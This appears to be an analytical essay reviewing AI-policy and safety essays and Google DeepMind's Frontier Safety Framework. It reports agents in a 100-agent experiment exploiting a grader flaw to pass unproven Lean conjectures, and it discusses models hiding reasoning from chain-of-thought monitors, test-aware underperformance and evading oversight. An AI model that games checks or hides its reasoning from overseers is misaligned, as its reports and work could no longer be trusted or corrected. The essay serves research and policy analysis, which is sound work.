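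The essay on societies of agents also seems to have grown out of earlier work. In March, James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and two coauthors argued against the idea of the "singularity" as a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. They called this idea "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption" and drew a comparison with the major transitions in evolution. Six months later, his two coauthors made a similar case at the institute, with Manyika in place of Evans. Both texts cover the same subject, make the same evolutionary comparison and use the phrase "next intelligence explosion". Readers can reasonably treat the March paper as background to the essay, though not as the same text.

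The two also differ in tone. The paper's phrase "almost certainly wrong" is a strong claim about a view that many people who worry about AI take seriously. The essay's social media description says only that AGI may arrive in another way, which few would dispute. A critic who answered only the description would miss the stronger claim, which two of the essay's authors had already published. But quoting that claim as the essay's view would attribute it to Manyika, who didn't sign the paper.

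### From a study to an essay: the 100 agents

*Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* very probably retells an experiment that six Google DeepMind researchers published around the beginning of September. Constantin (2026) described the experiment in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, a week before the institute opened. The essay's title closely matches the experiment and the timing fits, but this doesn't prove the connection, and the essay could be about a follow-up. It would be safer to check that the essay's references include the paper before citing the two together.

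The researchers ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's models, and gave each a mathematical persona and its own isolated computing environment. They asked the agents to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate grading program decided whether a submission passed.

The agents were supposed to work together through a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. When a submission passed, the system automatically added the file to the library for the other agents to study. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to get around the checks "will be detected", but only the grader enforced the rule.

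The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 of the 71 problems. One agent then got stuck and, while looking for a way forward, found a flaw in the grader that let a submission pass without proving the conjecture. Constantin reported that twenty-seven minutes later, all 71 problems had passed. As many as 34 of the conjectures may therefore have passed without a real proof.

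The library helps explain the speed. It was meant to share one agent's good ideas with the other 99, but it shared bad ideas just as effectively. Because the grader had accepted the false proof, the system filed it with the real ones as an example to learn from, so no agent had to persuade another to cheat. A handful of agents with access to the library could have produced much the same result, so the automatic sharing is perhaps more important than the size of the swarm.

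According to Constantin, 14% of the 100 agents cheated and about a quarter objected by auditing the work, boycotting or filing complaints. At least 60 or so did neither. The article's headline gave only the 14% figure, although nearly twice as many agents objected. A headline about the swarm trying to police itself would have been equally accurate.

The researchers designed the case study to see how agents collaborate. They hadn't planned to test for cheating, which makes the behaviour more interesting but also makes the percentages a poor guide to what other swarms would do. All 100 agents ran on the same model, so they were much less independent of one another than 100 people would be. A different grader, or a library that held files back for inspection, might have produced no cheating at all. To estimate a rate, the researchers would have to repeat the run many times and change one condition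 at a time.

A short essay for the public has to leave out some of this, and it can omit the start time and the name of the programming language without misleading anyone. It should keep the fact that the numbers came from a single run, and it should explain the library's role, because otherwise the 27 minutes look like evidence that AI agents generally tend to cheat. It is also easy to leave out the 37 honest proofs, which came first, took less than an hour, and were the kind of result the researchers had been looking for. The essay's title mentions only the misconduct and the response to it.

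The word "whistleblower" also needs care. Human whistleblowers usually know that their employer may retaliate, which is why people admire their decision to speak up. The agents in this experiment had no jobs to lose, and their instructions prohibited cheating. Some of the agents that complained may only have been following those instructions while other copies of the same model did not. A reader should cite the study for the numbers. If the essay goes on to argue that companies could rely on agents to watch one another, that argument is its author's own, and one run with 25 objectors and a fully compromised problem set is weak evidence for it.

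## Weighing what the essays claim

The essay on the agent swarm probably rests on an experiment that other researchers could repeat. Most of the institute's essays rely instead on other support, such as an economic model, a comparison of policies or an analogy with biology, each of which needs a different check. The essay on reasoning transparency has the most technical research behind it, some of it done by one of the essay's two authors.

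### The case for reasoning transparency

The DeepMind Institute home page summarizes Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan's thesis. People can check a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes while working on a problem, for signs of deception and scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate). Shah and Dragan want developers to work to keep this possible.

Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests. The model can't find the fault, so it edits the tests until the program passes. The program then appears to work, but the model's chain of thought may show its decision to edit the tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

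A deceptive model would do better to leave its plan out of the text. The argument that it can't rests on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer passes its input up through a stack of layers to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then starts again at the bottom layer with that token added to the text. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower layers only through that token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compared the text to the notes a person makes during a hard maths problem. A model can tell a simple lie without notes, but a plan with many steps, each depending on the last, is much harder to carry out that way.

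Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already made this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). A speaker in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* acknowledged Shah as one of their advisers. They admitted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and recommended using the method alongside others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that chains of thought may be imperfect. The institute's essay therefore brings an established argument to a wider audience, and the 2025 paper is the one to cite for its origin.

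The protection depends on the model's design. A recurrent network carries hidden numbers from one token to the next, so a long calculation can run inside the model without showing up in the text. A model with a continuous latent chain of thought feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of writing words.

### Calculating opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), all at Google DeepMind, found a way to quantify this danger in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. The researchers measured it using circuit depth, a concept from the theory of computation, rather than counting layers, because researchers disagree about what a layer is and some layers do more computation than others.

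They redraw the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count once, and operations that have to wait for each other add up. The depth of the function f that a network computes is then

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here C is any circuit that computes f, and P is a path through it from input to output. The formula finds the length of the longest path in each circuit, then takes the smallest of those lengths. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without that restriction, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit. To get the *opaque* depth, the researchers mark the steps people can read, such as written tokens, and measure only the stretches between them.

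Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero (1 step). The four neurons work in parallel, so the layer adds 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the same function (1 step), which adds 4.
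- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which adds 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Ten copies of this network can be connected in a row, so that each copy's output becomes the next one's input. If nobody can interpret the numbers passing between the copies, the longest opaque path is 10 × 9 = 90. If each of those numbers corresponds to a readable word, every opaque path ends at the next word, so the longest one is still 9, even though the arithmetic is the same.

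Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models that anyone can download. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

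The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds just eight steps to the smallest model's total. Making ordinary transformers bigger therefore weakens the protection slowly, but a change of design could weaken it at once. If the smallest Gemma model fed 1,000 unreadable "thoughts" back into itself, one after another, the bound would rise from 4,490 to roughly 4.5 million. For a model with a lasting memory that people can't read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found no bound.

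These numbers count elementary operations, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 thoughts. They are also upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real model is usually impractical. A regulator could use a bound below the legal limit to prove that a model complied, but a bound above the limit wouldn't show whether it did.

### A limit on depth or proof of monitoring

Shah and Dragan propose that developers either keep opaque serial depth under a limit or show that people can monitor a less readable system just as well.

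A limit needs a rule about which steps count as readable, because otherwise a company could meet any limit by calling its hidden states interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that choice to whoever uses the measure. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a stricter rule. A step counts as readable only if the model learned to produce its tokens by imitating material that people can understand. The developer also must not add new tokens or signals that lack a meaning people can understand, or retrain the model to use familiar words as a code for its internal states.

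This version is useful because a company can calculate the number before training starts, from the planned design and training method. But Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave out most of what happens later. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can make a chain of thought illegible without changing the number, so a model could stay well under the limit while writing notes that only it could follow. They therefore call depth an imperfect proxy and want developers to report it alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor a model. They also want companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on the output of a deep one, because the shallow model might pick up a skill such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

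The other half of Shah and Dragan's proposal requires direct tests. One approach that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest is to ask questions about a model's reasoning and see whether a reader can answer them from the text alone, then to search hard for questions the reader can't answer. This gets closer to what matters than depth does, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which tasks to use or how hard to push the model. The words "just as well" also need a fixed baseline, because if ordinary chains of thought become harder to read each year, matching them will become easier for an opaque system.

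People were already debating the issue when the essay appeared. At the start of September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", which loops a computation through part of the network, in its forthcoming Astra model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, explained that the method is commercially attractive because it saves computing power when customers are complaining about cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote the Redwood paper, said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

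Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki later stated that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A factor of two is small compared with the thousandfold increase in the Gemma illustration. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design when it released the model, so outsiders can't work out the depth of the newer models from his statement or check whether it is true.

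Pachocki also made the best objection to a limit on depth. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, developers could all respect the limit and still lose the ability to read their models. The limit would still be useful, since a model that has to write its reasoning down at least gives people something to study. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, noted that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in July. Winter (2026) made a related legal argument in *Suspicious Minds*, that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability.

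### Hassabis's framework for frontier AI

A limit on depth would need someone to enforce it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body that could do so, and he listed human-readable reasoning among the practices its tests should check for. He wrote that companies and countries are racing so hard that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology, and that even experts disagree about what will happen. He concluded that governments need a way to test the most capable models, and that the testing must be able to change as quickly as the models do.

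The United States would set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers, is funded by the industry and is supervised by a federal agency. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it was developed or whether it was openly released. Models from startups or universities below the thresholds would be exempt.

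At first, companies would voluntarily share a model for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, attempts to get around safeguards, and deception. The body would update them perhaps every quarter. Companies would help design the early tests, but eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

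Some of the wording is looser than the summaries suggest. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that handed over a model two days before release would comply. Hassabis did not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how long it would last. In the published text, the board "includes" independent experts. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further and described a board with an independent majority. The difference matters because the body depends on the industry for most of its money.

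Tying testing to a model's release is a bigger weakness. A laboratory can use a new model internally for months, including to build the next one, and never submit it for testing. Hassabis lists control of self-improving systems among the coming problems, and such a system would do its most dangerous work before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while a program was grading their performance, not while serving customers. A rule that applied once a model reached a certain capability level, even if its developer used it only internally, would address this better.

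Open models pose another problem, because excluding a model from the American market would stop companies there from selling it but would do little about copies downloaded abroad. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities and graver biological and nuclear ones.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a doubt about all schemes of this kind, though she didn't discuss Hassabis's. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Secret tests would help with that, but not with a model that recognised it was being tested and behaved well because of it. Hassabis has a partial answer, since he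 would make the tests compulsory only after they had proved "effective and robust". That seems workable for cyberattack and biology, where experts can check whether a model's advice is any good, but nobody yet knows what would count as proof for loss of control.

#### How governments and rivals responded

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories before he published. He told Axios that the signals from the administration were "very positive" and that the other leaders agreed in broad terms. This is his own account of private conversations, and he did not say that the administration or the rival laboratories had committed to anything. He wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026.

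The timing helped Hassabis. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A company that has watched this happen to a competitor has commercial reasons to prefer a predictable 30-day review. Those reasons help explain the warm reception, though they don't make the review a bad idea.

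Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) wrote that it was not enough to have the measures safety advocates had concentrated on, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Axios reported that he favoured an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. Both men accept that Washington should regulate their companies, and they differ mainly over who should hold the authority. An aviation-style agency would answer directly to the government. Hassabis's body could probably pay engineers better and move faster, but the companies it tested would fund it.

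Critics such as Connor Leahy, who wants superintelligence prohibited, think better testing doesn't address the main problem. Legg's cautious interest in Amodei's plan to pace development is at least consistent with the slowdown clause. Companies can also slow down without a standards body. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Neither did so under Hassabis's framework, and a company that slows down alone can speed up again at any time.

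### Economic policy for AGI

Hassabis ended his framework by asking what economic models would help everyone thrive if AGI made goods abundant. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) starts with the harder period before that abundance and compares eleven policies for managing the disruption that AI may cause. Jacobs and Imas both work at Google DeepMind, Imas as its director of AGI economics, so neither is an outside author.

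They judge each policy by whether it improves welfare and resilience, gives people agency and democratic power, is feasible, and holds up across scenarios. The last criterion matters because nobody knows how much work AI will replace. A scheme that works well during a modest rise in unemployment might collapse if most jobs disappeared.

The working paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers twenty-four labour, welfare and tax measures, so anyone citing the comparison should specify the version. It considers futures ranging from mild shocks to a theoretical economy with no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

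In decision theory, the regret of a policy p in a future s is the gap between what p achieves there and what the best available policy q would have achieved. A planner who wants to avoid the worst mistakes chooses

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{s}\ \left[\max_{q} U(q,s) - U(p,s)\right]$$

where U is how good the outcome is. The chosen policy may not be the best in any single future, but it is never terribly far from the best. Policy writers often use "least regret" more loosely, for measures that people would be glad to have whatever happened.

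A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn more. In a hypothetical scheme with a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a rate of 50%, someone with no income receives $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000, and people who earn more than that pay tax, so someone earning $40,000 pays $8,000.

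The scheme does well on welfare because payments rise automatically when earnings fall. Its effect on agency is mixed. Recipients can spend the money as they like, and no official has to decide whether they have looked hard enough for work. But people who live mainly on a government payment depend on future governments to keep it going, and they can't go on strike. The scheme does better on feasibility than most ideas about AGI, since the United States ran several experiments with negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982. Recipients worked somewhat less but did not stop working in large numbers, although the economy at the time had plenty of jobs for them to go back to.

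Durability is the hardest test. The table applies the same illustrative rates to 100 people, each of whom either earns $40,000 or earns nothing.

| | Mild shock | Near-total loss of work |
|---|---|---|
| People earning $40,000 | 95 | 5 |
| People earning nothing | 5 | 95 |
| Tax from earners | $760,000 | $40,000 |
| Payments to the others | $60,000 | $1,140,000 |
| Balance | $700,000 surplus | $1,100,000 shortfall |

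The payment formula works in both futures, but in the second the government would have to fund the payments by taxing profits or owning part of the capital that had replaced the workers. Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* sorts the main proposals for doing this. The working paper's treatment of taxes on AI companies deserves close reading, because Alphabet would be among those paying them.

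Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has a different order of priorities. In a milder scenario, the company would begin with expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular industries and relief for basic needs. It would turn to basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared ownership only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and it says it is less certain about that case. Unemployment insurance is simpler because most rich countries already have it, but it usually pays people who have lost a job, so it would miss graduates who never found one.

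The working paper's method deserves more scrutiny than its conclusion. The evaluation was automated and used multiple agents. If those agents were language models, they had probably learned from much the same economics, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent economists. A simple way to check the ranking would be to have a human panel score the same measures against the same criteria. No experiment can settle how a policy would work in an economy without labour, so the ranking is best read as organised judgement.

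#### When the economy would change

Imas returned to the subject in October with the economist Andrew Koh and with Legg. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), they tried to explain why AI agents have improved so fast while the wider economy has changed so little. Their answer is that most tests measure an agent working alone, whereas businesses depend on many workers cooperating.

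They describe two thresholds for AI: competence, meaning skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, and coordination, meaning the ability of agents to work together. The economic effects depend on which threshold AI crosses. In a note on Substack, Imas described AI that crosses both as superintelligence. Coordination could have the more visible effects because it determines how large a company can get. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the work on the market. If agents coordinate cheaply, firms could grow much larger, and a few enormous ones might replace many smaller ones.

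This claim rests on a theoretical model, which shows what follows from certain assumptions about competing organisations. Slow adoption, regulation and fear of lawsuits could also explain why the economy looks much the same. But statisticians can check the three authors' prediction that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. This matters for the policy essay because if pay falls while people keep their jobs, unemployment insurance pays them nothing, while a negative income tax starts to pay once their earnings drop far enough. The model therefore gives some support to the policy that the working paper recommends, though Imas worked on both.

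### Societies of agents and superintelligence

Bratton and colleagues also think coordination matters more than the ability of any single model. They argue that if AGI arrives through societies of agents, people will have to learn to govern those networks. As evidence, they cite several jumps in ability in the history of life that came from combining what already existed, such as when single cells joined into bodies and when humans pooled knowledge through culture.

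The analogy shows that this route is possible, but not that AI will take it or that a single model could not get there first. Natural selection also had a very long time to suppress cheating among the cells of a body, and cancer occurs when that suppression fails. Engineers building networks of agents will have a few years at most. In the 100-agent study, which is more direct evidence than biology, the shared library that spread good proofs also spread a cheat. A coordination benchmark of the kind Imas and colleagues want would need to record what the agents were cooperating to do as well as how well they cooperated.

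In *What comes after AGI?* (November 2026), Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, treats coordination as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models trained on more data, new technological paradigms, and self-improvement. Genewein thinks these routes can compound, and that the period after AGI is becoming a subject for experiments and policy rather than philosophical speculation.

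Distinguishing the four routes is useful if they call for different precautions, and they seem to. Governments can track the scaling of models through purchases of chips and electricity. A new paradigm might need little extra hardware, and if it involved reasoning without words, it would raise Shah and Dragan's worry about opaque depth. Self-improvement happens largely inside laboratories, so Hassabis's review before release wouldn't cover it. The routes might not compound as claimed, because they could also compete for the same chips and researchers, or get stuck at the same bottleneck, such as the time that real-world experiments take. Evidence on how fast they reinforce each other would help settle this.

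### Utopia, work and global benefit

Cave argues that averting catastrophe is too small an ambition. If AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want, which requires some picture of a good future. Cave acknowledges how badly this can go, citing the twentieth century, when governments killed millions in pursuit of perfect societies. He therefore recommends a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", aimed at creating the conditions in which people can flourish.

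In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper made the classic objection to utopianism, that anyone with a blueprint for the ideal society will come to treat opponents as obstacles, and since nobody can prove which ideal is right, the argument tends to end in force. Popper preferred to remove specific evils one at a time and check the results. Cave's humility answers much of this objection, because a utopian who expects to be wrong will leave room to change course. It also brings Cave's position close to Popper's, since a utopianism that only ever proposes modest, reversible steps might be hard to tell apart from Popper's approach.

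Cave's principles could still differ from ordinary cautious reform in their choice of aims. Removing evils gives little guidance about what people should do all day if machines do most of the work. The institute took up that question by the end of October in *What is work for?*, and published an essay on AI in research, *Bending the Curve of Discovery*, at around the same time. Cave's argument is philosophical, so the way to test it is to look for a case where its principles would lead to a different decision than ordinary cautious reform would. A good case would be a government deciding whether to shorten the working week or to subsidise jobs that AI could do.

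*The case for global benefit from AI* addresses how people worldwide can benefit from AI, which the other proposals handle awkwardly. Curi listed "global access" among the opening subjects, but access is not the same as benefit. A free chatbot gives a student in Nairobi access to AI, while most of the profit and the tax on it may stay in the United States. Hassabis hopes that his American standards body will lead to international rules under which everyone can benefit, yet he doesn't give other countries a role in running the body. The negative income tax has the same gap. If an AI agent replaced call-centre workers in both the United States and Manila, an American scheme would support only the American workers, and the Philippine government might have no AI company to tax.

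## Telling an institute essay from a decision by Google DeepMind's safety teams

The proposals in the institute's essays do not bind Google. When the company holds back a model or adds a safeguard, it acts through its safety teams, its internal review bodies and a written procedure, the Frontier Safety Framework. Outsiders can easily confuse an essay with a decision because some of the same people work on both.

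Shah and Dragan's institute essay proposes either a limit on opaque serial depth or proof of equally good monitoring. Google DeepMind's current procedure, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), contains neither requirement. It mentions chain-of-thought monitoring only as an example of a safeguard that Google might use. Although both authors work on safety at the company, their proposal is not a promise by Google to keep its models' reasoning readable.

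### Teams and councils

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described the technical teams in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). The AGI Safety and Alignment team worked on severe risks from advanced systems. Some of its members studied how to supervise and interpret models, while others built and ran tests for dangerous capabilities. A separate team, Gemini Safety, trained the current models to behave safely. Dragan led the organisation that contained both teams, and Legg was executive sponsor of the AGI team. This description predates the change of leadership in August 2026, so the names and reporting lines may be out of date.

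*Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a company post from April 2025, described two councils above the researchers. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analysed risks from AGI and recommended safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Version 2.0 of the framework, published two months earlier, listed both councils among the bodies that could approve the company's response to a dangerous capability.

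Version 3.1 names neither and leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Its governance section is a single paragraph stating that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities, without saying to whom. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The councils may well still exist under the same names, but the current framework doesn't specify who would refuse a release or whether Legg would have a vote.

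Google DeepMind also employs people who study ethics and society. The philosopher Iason Gabriel wrote *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) with Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and colleagues. They examined the risks of an assistant acting on a person's behalf, such as manipulation, misplaced trust and unequal access. Their paper is closer to an institute essay than to a safety test because they argue for what developers should do. The framework gives ethics researchers no defined role in a release decision.

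Many everyday safety decisions fall outside the framework. Google (2026) lists separate content policies on subjects such as child safety and medical information. If Gemini gives someone bad advice about a medicine, the relevant rules are in those policies.

### How the framework applies to a new model

The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could put a model on a path to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each, using a scale from the American research organisation RAND. Security mostly means stopping anyone from stealing or altering a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

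| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable result | Level 2+ |
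| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second threshold when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

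#### Early warning

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these thresholds before its first release outside the company. The main tests are early warning evaluations, each based on a specific way harm could happen. Testers give the model suitable tools and extra computing power because a criminal or a customer might do the same. They also do this because a model that looks harmless in a plain chat window may be more capable with help.

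The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level. A model that crosses it could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then study how close the model is and write a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. But if they decide that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, they may plan only to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change a threshold after a model has crossed it. Outsiders would therefore need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

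For the two research thresholds, Google DeepMind may also use information about how much AI is speeding up its own work. This is probably better evidence than any benchmark, since outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than the company does, but nobody outside the company can check it.

A later version of the same model gets a new full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that the company believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Under the framework, versions generally count as the same model if their basic abilities come from the same foundational training run.

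#### Safeguards and acceptable risk

Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, checking users' identities and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. If a model might act against its developer's wishes, the company can also audit the model's actions and limit what it can access. Staff then estimate the remaining risk.

That estimate can account for what other companies' models already offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without generative AI, 3% with a rival's poorly guarded model on the market, and 3.2% if Google releases its own model too. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, so by that measure the increase is 2.2 percentage points. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it can instead consider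 the 0.2 points that its own model would add.

The smaller number fairly measures what this one release would change, and withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equally capable one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the problem, writing that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

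A model that has reached a Critical Capability Level also needs a safety case, which is a structured, assessable argument showing how the company has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind doesn't define "acceptable" with a number. It says its judgments will often be partly subjective and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same safety case justifies releasing the model.

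#### The decision and what comes after it

The unnamed governance function must accept the remaining risk before an external release. For the research and misalignment thresholds, it must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as letting a model automate AI research or build internal security systems. By covering internal use, the framework goes further than the standards body Hassabis proposed, which would test models before release.

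Two gaps remain. The company promises its full assessment before a model's first *external* release, so Google could use a new model internally before then, although the framework calls for risk management throughout development. The approval rules for deployment also don't apply to further development, so Google could keep training a model it had judged too risky to deploy.

After release, the company watches for incidents and may revise the safety case. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments where that would help. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind refers readers to safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for summaries.

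### Gemini 4 Argon

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and released it generally on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety.

The framework allows Google to skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. The September release looks like a case the exception was meant for, but that doesn't show that Google used it.

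Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed results, and its clearest findings are on AI research. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning the whole process of developing AI had not become much faster. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. If both findings are right, Argon falls short of the framework's two research thresholds, since one requires substantial acceleration and the other requires a model to do a research team's whole job.

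These findings are less alarming than Amodei's statement a month earlier that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. Both could be true, because Google's findings cover only Google, and because AI can take over parts of a researcher's job well before overall progress speeds up. If AI writes code ten times faster but each experiment still takes two weeks to run, the laboratory won't progress ten times faster.

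Google had outside testers for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and manipulation, and the report has a section on independent external testing for each. It has no such section where it compares Argon with the loss-of-control thresholds, although loss of control takes up more of the report than any of those subjects. Outsiders may have contributed in other ways. But independent testing would be most useful for loss of control, because the methods are least settled there and the evidence about research speed comes from inside the company.

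The report also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the chemical and biological tests. A model that recognised a test might hide what it could do, making a low score falsely reassuring. Elsewhere, Google assessed whether Argon cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or oversteps its authority, the kind of behaviour the 100-agent experiment revealed by accident.

Google doesn't disclose this much about every model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered the four risk areas of the time and treated misalignment as exploratory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in the 100-agent experiment, Google published only a short summary of the framework tests. The model reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached.

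*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities", fifteen days after Argon's general release. Argon's results don't automatically apply to Carbon. The framework requires a full assessment if Carbon came from a new foundational training run. If Carbon is a later version of Argon, the company first had to judge whether the new abilities were large enough to need one. One of the critical thresholds concerns strong cybersecurity skills, so a careful citation should name the model along with the result.

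### The technical programme

The safeguards in the framework draw on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). Legg, Dragan and Popa were among its authors. They sort the ways AGI could cause severe harm into four kinds:

- Misuse, when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm.
- Misalignment, when a model knowingly does something its developer didn't intend.
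- Mistakes, when a model causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks, when harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

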